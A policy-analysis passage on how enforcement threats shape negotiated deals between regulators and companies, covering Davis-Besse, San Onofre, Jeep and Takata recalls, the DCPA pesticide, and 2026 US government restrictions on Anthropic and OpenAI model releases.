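A company that uses the Audit Policy also commits itself to monitoring its own compliance. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested whether companies kept this kind of promise at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through.

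If Short and Toffel are right, a threat can get a company to promise more while making it less likely to keep its promises, so a stronger threat may not produce better voluntary action. The bargaining model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a company carries out whatever it agrees to. An agency that only counts agreements would also miss the problem, because it would see the additional promises but not whether companies kept them.

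Short and Toffel think a threat can weaken a company's sense that it ought to obey. Managers who monitor a plant because they believe in monitoring will probably look harder for problems than managers who do it to relieve pressure from the EPA. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep severe penalties available but leave the threat unspoken.

The result could also come from differences between companies. An agency is more likely to threaten a reluctant company, and a reluctant company is less likely to keep a promise whether or not the agency threatened it. Researchers did not assign the threats at random, so statistical adjustments may not fully account for these differences.

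If reluctance is the explanation, threats could still do a lot of good. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 promise to monitor themselves without a threat, and 16 do it. With a threat, 60 promise and 36 do it. The share that keep their promise falls from 80 to 60 percent, but the number more than doubles. The agency would be wrong, however, to assume that all 60 companies were monitoring themselves.

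A recall is a simpler commitment than years of self-monitoring, and an outsider can check whether the product is still on sale. But companies can also carry out recalls badly. The HHS auditors found that some never sent the progress reports the FDA had asked for. How quickly a company agrees is therefore a poor measure of how well a threat worked.

In 1991 the EPA began its 33/50 program, which asked companies to voluntarily go beyond legal requirements and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the program in the chemical industry and found that companies had a strong incentive to join if doing so might spare them legal liability and the cost of mandatory rules. They also estimated that joining reduced releases. But Toffel and Short reviewed this study along with similar research and concluded that voluntary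 programs generally had very little effect. There is therefore better evidence that the prospect of regulation leads companies to join voluntary programs than that it ensures they follow through.

### From fines to emergency orders

An emergency order could have a stronger or weaker shadow effect than a $48,000 fine. It can stop a whole product, so a company has far more to lose, but it is also much less likely. In the bargaining model, a company has as much reason to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million. Real managers may not treat the two alike. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, no earlier study of environmental compliance had formally compared the effects of likelier and larger penalties. The paper mill data can't resolve the question for emergency orders, because the largest fine in them was $600,000.

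The FDA has also used its food recall power far less often than regulators fined mills. Regulators fined at least one mill somewhere in most years, and the effect still seemed to fade. The FDA has ordered only one food recall, in 2018. Food companies may remember that order longer than they would a fine, but they would have to remember it several times as long for it to influence them today.

The Audit Policy is an even less direct guide. It excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an "imminent and substantial" danger, the cases emergency powers exist for. A company might readily report a missing form but hide a defect that could shut down its main product.

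Large companies may also respond differently from small ones. Gray and Shadbegian's *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (2005) found that, in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. That gives some reason to think a large company would take an order seriously even if it had grown used to inspectors. But the paper industry had many owners, and each mill could learn from what happened to dozens of others.

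An emergency power over an industry with only five companies would be much harder to study. If the agency issued an order against one and the other four became more careful, researchers would have no similar companies left for comparison. They would struggle to tell whether the four feared the next order or had learned from the first company's accident that their own products were dangerous.

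## Whether negotiated shutdowns and consent orders protect as well as orders

Even when a threat makes a company negotiate, the agency can still settle for too little. The fair test is to compare the settlement with what an order would have achieved, allowing for delays and possible defeat in court. That usually takes guesswork because no order was written. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, though, NRC staff wrote a complete shutdown order before dropping it for a deal. The agency's inspector general, its commissioners and GAO then disagreed about whether the deal was good.

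### Cracks at similar reactors

The core of a reactor like Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's lid and guide the control rods, which shut the reactor down. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. Most of the cracks ran lengthwise, but some in two reactors at Oconee, South Carolina, ran around the nozzle. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the lid. Cooling water would escape through the hole, and the core can melt without enough water.

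On August 3, 2001, the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 US reactors of this type. The agency asked the owners of the 12 most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31, which meant shutting down, or to explain why they could safely wait. Owners had to answer the bulletin but did not have to inspect, as an NRC official pointed out in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). By November 1, owners had inspected ten of the 12 or agreed to do so in time, according to the NRC inspector general's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

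The prospect of an order may have persuaded one of the last owners to agree. In a November 1 email titled *Meeting to Discuss Orders*, Burkhart (2001) called NRC staff together to finalize shutdown orders for Davis-Besse and for Surry 2, a reactor in Virginia. The next day Surry's owner, Dominion, told the agency that it would shut the reactor down before the deadline. In *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, Gunter and Lochbaum (2002) credit the threat of an order. They worked for two groups critical of the NRC and based their account on the agency's internal records. But Dominion had another good reason to act, because in October it had found cracks in ten nozzles at Surry 1, the reactor next door.

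The NRC allowed a Michigan reactor to run until January 19 because it had already been shut for part of the year, leaving only Davis-Besse.

### The draft order

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until March 30, 2002, when it planned to shut the reactor down for refueling. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might strain the winter electricity supply. It also argued that its past inspections showed the nozzles were sound.

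NRC staff were not convinced. Samuel Collins, the head of the agency's reactor office, set out their case in a memo with the final draft order attached (Collins (2001), *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*). All six other reactors from the same designer had leaking, cracked nozzles, and in three of them some cracks ran around the nozzle. FirstEnergy had examined 65 of its 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, and had never examined four of them. The company said it had missed nozzles because deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, were in the way. The plant's license forbade any leak of this kind, so the staff thought it "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was already violating it.

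Collins wrote that the order would follow five days after the NRC's commissioners were notified. FirstEnergy could avoid it by agreeing to inspect by December 31. If the company refused, the order would take effect immediately, and asking for a hearing would not suspend it. So the usual argument for settling, that a company can drag out a fight for years while the danger continues, was fairly weak here.

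The date was the order's weak point. NRC staff had chosen December 31 to give owners time to book scarce inspection equipment, and an earlier draft included a note, in capitals, that the date had no technical basis. The commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be safe to run on December 31 but not a few days later, and staff had no good answer.

Gunter and Lochbaum trace the problem to October 31, when managers decided to make the order take effect at the end of the year instead of immediately. They have a point, because the argument that Davis-Besse was probably violating its license supported an immediate shutdown. Once the NRC had let the plant run for two more months to spare its owner trouble, it was hard to explain why it couldn't allow another six or seven weeks.

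### How the deal was made

On November 27, a senior NRC manager phoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company. The manager said a shutdown order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could do to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent its offer the same afternoon. It would shut down on February 16, the earliest date it said it could get new fuel. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, put off maintenance on backup safety systems, and dedicate an operator to a critical step in emergency cooling.

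Apart from the earlier date, these measures seem to have been worth little. FirstEnergy would lower the temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. Gunter and Lochbaum quote an NRC estimate that this would reduce a crack's growth over two months by less than 2 degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference. The "dedicated" operator had other duties. An NRC official who spoke to GAO considered the measures "window dressing", according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

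Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on November 28 to decide whether to accept the offer or issue the order. When a manager asked for a vote, three people voted for the order. The manager then asked whether anyone expected a nozzle failure or some other serious event before February 16, and nobody did. Collins accepted the offer the next day.

The second question was much easier to answer yes to than the first. The draft order said the NRC lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, whereas the second vote was about whether an accident was likely within a few weeks. A plant can be too dangerous to run and still probably go another seven weeks without an accident. Nobody kept minutes, so the only accounts of the two votes are what staff later told the inspector general.

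FirstEnergy might have accepted the earlier date. Its nuclear president told the inspector general that Davis-Besse would have shut down before December 31 if NRC technical staff had remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would have been enough. Collins confirmed that the company had offered to shut down without an order if the NRC found it necessary. The president had an obvious reason to sound cooperative afterward. But if the account is accurate, the threat of an order had already made the company willing to shut down, and the NRC accepted close to the weakest deal available.

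### What was known and what came out later

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, but only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it was just over an inch long. On March 7, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from the leaking nozzles had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge. GAO called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The plant stayed shut for two years.

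The corrosion had probably taken several years, so the deal did not cause it. An order would have led to the cavity's discovery about seven weeks earlier. The lining held and the delay hurt nobody, but the NRC had accepted a much larger risk than it realized. The table separates what the NRC knew when it made the deal from what came out afterwards.

| Subject | Known in November 2001 | Learned later |
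|---|---|---|
| Cracks | All six similar reactors had them, so Davis-Besse probably did too | Five nozzles had cracks, about as serious as staff had predicted |
| Corrosion | Boric acid can corrode steel, and deposits hid some nozzles | Acid had eaten through the lid to its lining |
| Past inspections | FirstEnergy had missed many nozzles | FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC |
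| Extra operator | Staff thought one person would have this task alone | The operator would also have other duties |
| Emergency cooling | Staff relied on it to limit the damage from an accident | It had serious defects and might have failed |

The last entry comes from a 2003 NRC inspection that Public Citizen (2003) described. The emergency cooling system would have had to work if the lining had burst.

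The NRC already had some of the information that came out later. According to GAO, the agency's own inspector at the plant saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000 but did not realize how serious it was. A 1987 industry study had found that concentrated boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year. The people who made the deal didn't connect these facts. That was a serious failure of oversight, but it would probably have affected an order too, since staff drafted the order in response to the cracks and had not considered corrosion.

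### Did the owner's finances decide it?

In December 2002, the inspector general concluded that staff had let the plant keep running largely to reduce what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The inspector general also found that staff had informally demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before ordering a shutdown, though the NRC may act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe. Proving there was a leak would have required shutting down the reactor to inspect it.

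Nine days later, the NRC's chairman replied on the commissioners' behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one of the five findings and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Meserve argued that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied that a plant is safe, and that its experts had agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. He also said that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the cracks were about as serious as staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the decision because of corrosion that staff didn't know about. The commissioners did accept that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner.

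They were right about hindsight. The cavity doesn't show that the staff misjudged the cracks, and the inspection suggests that they judged them well. The reply on finances is less convincing. The unanimous vote that Meserve relied on was a second vote, taken after three people had voted for the order. Staff also told the inspector general that they had chosen December 31 partly to avoid an undue financial burden on owners. One senior manager wrote in an email that it would "clearly be punitive" to shut a plant immediately and leave it idle while it waited for inspection equipment. So cost affected the timing. It is harder to say whether cost outweighed safety, and GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to settle that.

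The inspector general and the commissioners also disagreed about whether the threat was real. Collins told the inspector general that he had sent the commissioners the draft only to alert them, and that there was not yet enough basis to issue it. Yet he had written "I intend to issue" the order, and the agency's lawyers had not objected. The commissioners had "no doubt" that the NRC would have issued it if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date. If Collins's later account is right, he was bluffing about an order he had the authority to sign, and FirstEnergy's offer to shut down shows that a bluff can work. But FirstEnergy had some reason to doubt the threat, because the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history.

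GAO concluded in a 2004 report that the NRC's process for deciding on the deal "lacks credibility", and that the records were too thin to judge whether the decision was reasonable. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so staff used its guidance on license changes, which sets out five safety principles. According to the inspector general, staff told the commissioners' advisers that four of the five were not explicitly met, but that the plant could operate safely until February 16.

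GAO also examined the NRC's risk estimate, which multiplied two numbers:

- a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water
- a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core

Together these added about 1 in 18,500 per year to the risk of core damage. The NRC's guidance generally rules out license changes that add 1 in 100,000 or more, so this was about five times the limit. GAO's expert consultants thought the estimate was still too low because it ignored corrosion.

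In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) called it "not factually correct" to say that its risk estimate exceeded the levels it generally accepts. Its officials argued that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. But the NRC had put the risk over those weeks at about 1 in 200,000, and GAO noted that this was ten times what NRC guidance suggests for temporary exceptions.

At Davis-Besse, then, the deal fairly clearly protected the public less well than the order would have. The order was ready and would have taken effect immediately, and its only real weakness was a date that the NRC had chosen for the owners' convenience. But the deal did get the plant inspected six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy wanted, and if the NRC had been unable to issue an order, the cavity would have had those six weeks to grow.

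### San Onofre and the missing hearing

After FirstEnergy found the cavity, the NRC again relied on an agreement. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency sent the company a confirmatory action letter, which records what a plant's owner has promised to do. Ten years later, the NRC used the same kind of letter at San Onofre in California. In January 2012, a tube leaked in one of the plant's nearly new steam generators, and inspections found that many other tubes had worn down unexpectedly fast. Both reactors were already off when the NRC wrote to the owner, Southern California Edison, in March. The NRC's *The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's Decision in the San Onofre Confirmatory* (2013) describes the letter as confirming several actions Edison would take before restarting the reactors.

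The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked for a hearing that June. It argued that the NRC and Edison were in effect changing the plant's license by letter. Federal law gives the public the right to request a hearing when a license changes, and in such a hearing outsiders can bring their own experts and challenge the company's evidence before administrative judges. In November the commissioners passed the question to a licensing board, a panel of three such judges.

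Meanwhile, in April 2013, Edison asked to restart one reactor at partial power by the summer. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2013), the NRC had indicated it would allow this without a prior public hearing. On May 13 the board ruled unanimously for Friends of the Earth on the main question. NRC's *ASLB* (2013) summarized the decision as finding that this particular letter process was "effectively a license amendment proceeding".

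On June 7, Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good. Friends of the Earth (2013) attributed the decision to the ruling, which would have meant further delay. That is plausible, though the cost of maintaining an idle plant for more than a year may also have contributed.

A week later NRC staff (2013) asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling, or cancel its legal effect. They argued that nothing was left to decide because Edison no longer wanted to restart. Friends of the Earth and Natural Resources Defense Council (2013) opposed the request. The commissioners granted it that December because the case was moot, without finding the board's reasoning wrong. The next group to challenge such a letter can repeat the argument but can't rely on the ruling as precedent.

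While the reactors were off, the letter protected the public at least as well as an order would have, since neither reactor ran on worn tubes. The danger was that Edison and the NRC might agree on terms for restarting a damaged plant before any outsider could test the evidence. Edison gave up on restarting, so nobody knows whether those terms would have been safe. An NRC order to stay shut would have given Edison and anyone else harmed by the order a chance to request a hearing, as the draft order for Davis-Besse did. By using a letter, the agency avoided a possible hearing as well as paperwork.

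### A smaller Jeep recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can order a recall, but a carmaker can refuse and make the agency prove the defect in court. Chrysler did this over seat belts in the 1990s and won. In June 2013, after investigating for almost three years, NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million older Jeeps. Their fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a crash from behind could rupture them, and the agency linked 51 deaths to the resulting fires.

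Chrysler publicly refused and insisted that the Jeeps were not defective. Its chief executive then met privately in Chicago with the transportation secretary and the head of NHTSA. On June 18, the deadline for a formal answer, Chrysler agreed to recall 1.56 million Jeeps and fit them with a tow hitch, which would give the fuel tank some protection in low-speed crashes. Chrysler promised only to inspect the 1999 to 2004 Grand Cherokees, which made up most of the other Jeeps, and to replace certain hitches made by other companies.

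NHTSA had good reasons to settle. It had lost to Chrysler before, and the oldest Jeeps were already 20 years old, so owners would have scrapped many of them before a court case ended. But the later Grand Cherokees also had their tanks behind the axle. In 2015 a Georgia jury held Chrysler almost entirely responsible for the death of a four-year-old who burned in a 1999 model. The child died before the deal, but a full recall might have prevented similar deaths.

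The deal also did little to make Chrysler hurry. More than a year passed before dealers were fitting hitches in large numbers. NHTSA tried to fix this in July 2015 with a consent order covering 23 of the company's recalls. Chrysler accepted a penalty of up to $105 million and an independent monitor, and agreed to pay Jeep owners to bring in their vehicles or trade them in. A binding agreement with a monitor and penalties for delay would have been more useful in 2013, when more of the Jeeps were still on the road.

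### Takata's consent orders

NHTSA pressed Takata much harder. Takata was a Japanese supplier whose airbags could explode and spray metal fragments at people in the car. In November 2014, the agency asked Takata to extend a recall of driver's airbags from humid parts of the US to the whole country. Takata refused and questioned whether the law allowed NHTSA to demand this of a parts supplier. In February 2015, the agency began fining it $14,000 a day for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation.

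In May 2015, Takata acknowledged the defect and signed a consent order. NHTSA announced recalls of almost 34 million vehicles, which it later revised to about 19 million as carmakers removed duplicates. In a second consent order that November, Takata agreed to pay $70 million, and another $130 million if it broke the terms. It also agreed to phase out the explosive chemical that had caused the ruptures and to accept an independent monitor for five years. NHTSA and Takata amended the order in May 2016 to add another 35 to 40 million airbag inflators.

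The agency got far more than it had first asked for, and probably more than it could have ordered. It had no clear legal power to impose a monitor on a supplier or tell it which chemicals to use in future contracts. Noah objects to this sort of bargain because a company that signs gives up the chance to test the agency's authority in court. But there was strong evidence of danger, the terms were public, and Takata could afford good lawyers. Litigation over whether NHTSA could regulate a supplier this way might have taken years, while the airbags continued to deteriorate.

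NHTSA used compulsion as well as agreement. On the day of the second consent order, it also ordered Takata and 12 carmakers to coordinate their repairs and replace the most dangerous airbags first. But no agreement or order could produce tens of millions of new parts quickly, and several people later died in recalled cars that hadn't been repaired. The recall should also have come sooner. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into the airbags in 2009 and closed it the following year without finding a wider problem.

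### A weedkiller that stayed on sale

An agency can spend too long asking a company for data, as the EPA did with the pesticide DCPA. Farmers used it to control weeds around crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 the EPA required its manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies, including one on how the chemical affects the thyroid during development. Most were due by January 2016. AMVAC submitted some late, and others did not meet the EPA's requirements.

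In April 2022 the EPA gave formal notice that it intended to suspend DCPA because of the missing data. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August, after nine years of requests had failed to produce it. The company may already have been working on the study, but the timing suggests that the notice at least sped up the work.

In May 2023 the EPA published an assessment showing that pregnant workers who handled DCPA could be exposed to 4 to 20 times the amount the agency considered safe for a fetus. Such exposure could lead to low birth weight and lasting harm to the child's brain. AMVAC gave up the product's use on turf and offered other restrictions, but the EPA did not think they would make DCPA safe enough. The agency publicly warned farmworkers in April 2024. On August 6 it issued an emergency suspension, its first such action in almost 40 years. AMVAC soon said it would cancel its remaining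 US registrations, and the EPA completed the cancellation in October.

The EPA could not have issued the same order in 2013, because it did not yet have the evidence, and producing the key study was AMVAC's job. But it could have threatened to suspend the product over missing data as early as 2016. It waited six more years, while the company could keep selling DCPA without finding out how dangerous it was. Once the EPA used its emergency power, the company gave up within weeks, which suggests that the agency had been too reluctant to use it.

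### What separates good bargains from bad ones

These five cases are not a representative sample. Inspectors general and reporters rarely look into deals that go well, so bad bargains are probably easier to find than good ones. Still, some agencies did much better than others.

| Case | What the agency first wanted | What it got | Time taken | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Inspection by December 31, 2001 | Shutdown for inspection on February 16, 2002 | About 4 months from bulletin to deal | Public meetings, but not the draft order; reasons published a year later |
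| San Onofre | Specific actions before any restart | Permanent closure | Over 14 months from letter to closure | The board's ruling, but no full hearing on the plant's safety |
| Jeep | Recall of 2.7 million vehicles | Recall of 1.56 million and inspection of most others | 15 days from request to deal, after almost 3 years' investigation | The request and the refusal, but not the talks |
| Takata | Nationwide recall of driver's airbags | A much larger recall, penalties and a monitor | 6 months from request to first consent order | The consent orders and reports by the monitor |
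| DCPA | Missing safety studies | Late studies, then an emergency suspension | 11 years | The 2023 assessment, the 2024 warning and the order |

The cases differ most clearly in who bore the burden of delay. San Onofre's reactors were off during the talks, so every extra week cost Edison money and exposed nobody to a reactor running on worn tubes. Davis-Besse kept running and DCPA stayed on sale, so delay earned their owners money while other people bore the risk. NHTSA put some of the burden on Takata by fining it every day. An agency that can get a company to stop during negotiations is therefore in a much stronger position, even if it has to give way on other terms.

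It also helps if the agency decides on the least it will accept before it hears the company's offer. NRC staff began by asking whether they had reasonable assurance that Davis-Besse was safe and ended by asking whether an accident was likely before February 16. An agency can have good reasons to change its demand during talks, but FirstEnergy's offer contained little new evidence about the nozzles, and the staff recorded their analysis of the offer's benefits too poorly for anyone to check. When AMVAC offered new restrictions on DCPA, by contrast, the EPA judged them against the risk it had already published and turned them down.

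The cases also differ in whether the agency had to trust the company. The NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own inspections, which was false in important respects. Takata had an outside monitor, and NHTSA could reopen the terms when it learned that more airbags were dangerous. The 2013 Jeep deal had no monitor, and NHTSA needed a second agreement two years later to speed up the repairs.

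Publicity did not guarantee a good result. NHTSA publicly asked for a recall of 2.7 million Jeeps but settled for 1.56 million. But because the request was public, safety groups could see immediately how much the agency had given up and complain while most of the Jeeps were still on the road. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the public could read the NRC's dropped order only after the deal was done.

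## AI systems halted or restricted by regulators so far

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped an Anthropic AI product within a day of the government learning about a possible danger. The government said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw a new model. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to hold back its own new model when officials asked. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This episode is the closest to a test of the shadow effect in frontier AI, but the two companies were in very different positions.

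### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Although nobody had ordered it to, the company kept the model off the open market and gave it to selected organizations so that they could repair their own systems first.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a review by August 1. Companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier version, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The final text disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so companies could legally skip the review.

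Anthropic and the administration were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. A company with that history might well suspect that a safety request has another motive.

### From a phone call to an order in a day

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

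On the evening of June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But a source at Anthropic said a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat.

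The two accounts disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the problem. Both could be partly true, since officials may have talked for hours without sharing the evidence. In the kratom case, anyone can compare the FDA's formal letter with what the company did. But nobody has published a written request to Anthropic from before the order, so outsiders can't check what officials asked for or what Amodei replied.

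Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### How an export rule stopped a model everywhere

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

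The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were. It never told the company to cut off Americans, but it had that effect:

1. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model or transfer it to a foreign national.
2. US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". On Commerce's reading, a customer in Toronto and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own office both needed to be covered by a license.
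3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.
4. To be sure of obeying, it had to switch both models off for everyone.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the result a global kill switch. In practice it was a halt order, although Congress had never created a power to issue one. It also cut off people who were using the models for defense. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days.

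The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that nobody had previously used those grounds to impose a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

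A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the law didn't already cover it.

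Commerce could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports still don't cover finished programs. Rozenshtein thought Commerce had at least a plausible argument that a model's more dangerous answers could count as controlled technology. However, the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

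A court might therefore have ruled against the government. But if Anthropic had disobeyed the order to find out, it would have risked prosecution, much as GE said companies risked ruinous penalties by refusing a clean-up order. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In the bargaining model, a court is less likely to uphold an order with weak legal authority, but criminal penalties make it riskier for a company to test the order.

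Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it planned to seek an injunction. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before a court had seriously tested them.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the law required no such review for an "is informed" letter. The appeal of these letters is their speed, but without a review, nobody outside Commerce had to agree with Lutnick.

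### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government did not publish the Amazon report or its own analysis.

Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws when the company later tested them on the same problems, and every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

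The company had a large financial stake in those tests, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The fear could be reasonable even if the flaws in the report were minor. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If one group could get past the safeguards in a small way within days, another might later find a broader bypass. Anthropic acknowledged that somebody would probably find a broad bypass eventually. It was counting on several layers of defense to make that expensive and to catch attackers quickly.

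That worry applies to other strong models too, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. An administration official replied, in effect, that no other model had reached Mythos's level. This may be a reason to treat Anthropic differently, but the government didn't offer enough evidence for anyone else to check the official's claim.

Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If so, officials must have either done much of that work before Amazon called or finished it in less than a day. The order avoided the months of scientific review that slowed the FDA's food cases, but the public evidence fits Anthropic's description of the reported flaws better than it fits a cyber weapon.

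### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order. On June 26, Lutnick let selected US organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

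The company's promises went well beyond the bypass. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

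Officials had first asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and they got a fix plus a say in how Anthropic would release its next models. This is close to the arm-twisting that Noah objected to at the FDA. But Anthropic had its own reasons to agree. It had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years and had publicly called for a law letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and open process.

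The government was in a strong bargaining position because both models were off during the talks. Each day of delay cost Anthropic money, as delays had cost Edison at San Onofre. Lutnick also wrote that Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he gave no criteria for deciding whether it had broken them.

Short and Toffel's findings are a reason to be careful about promises made under an explicit threat, but the government can check some of Anthropic's promises itself. For example, it will notice if Anthropic doesn't send a model for testing as promised.

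### OpenAI limits its next model

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI sent the government the names of possible customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on July 9.

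OpenAI may have given in and limited its launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes roughly this argument, and OpenAI's own words give it some support. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company seems to have expected a longer delay if it refused.

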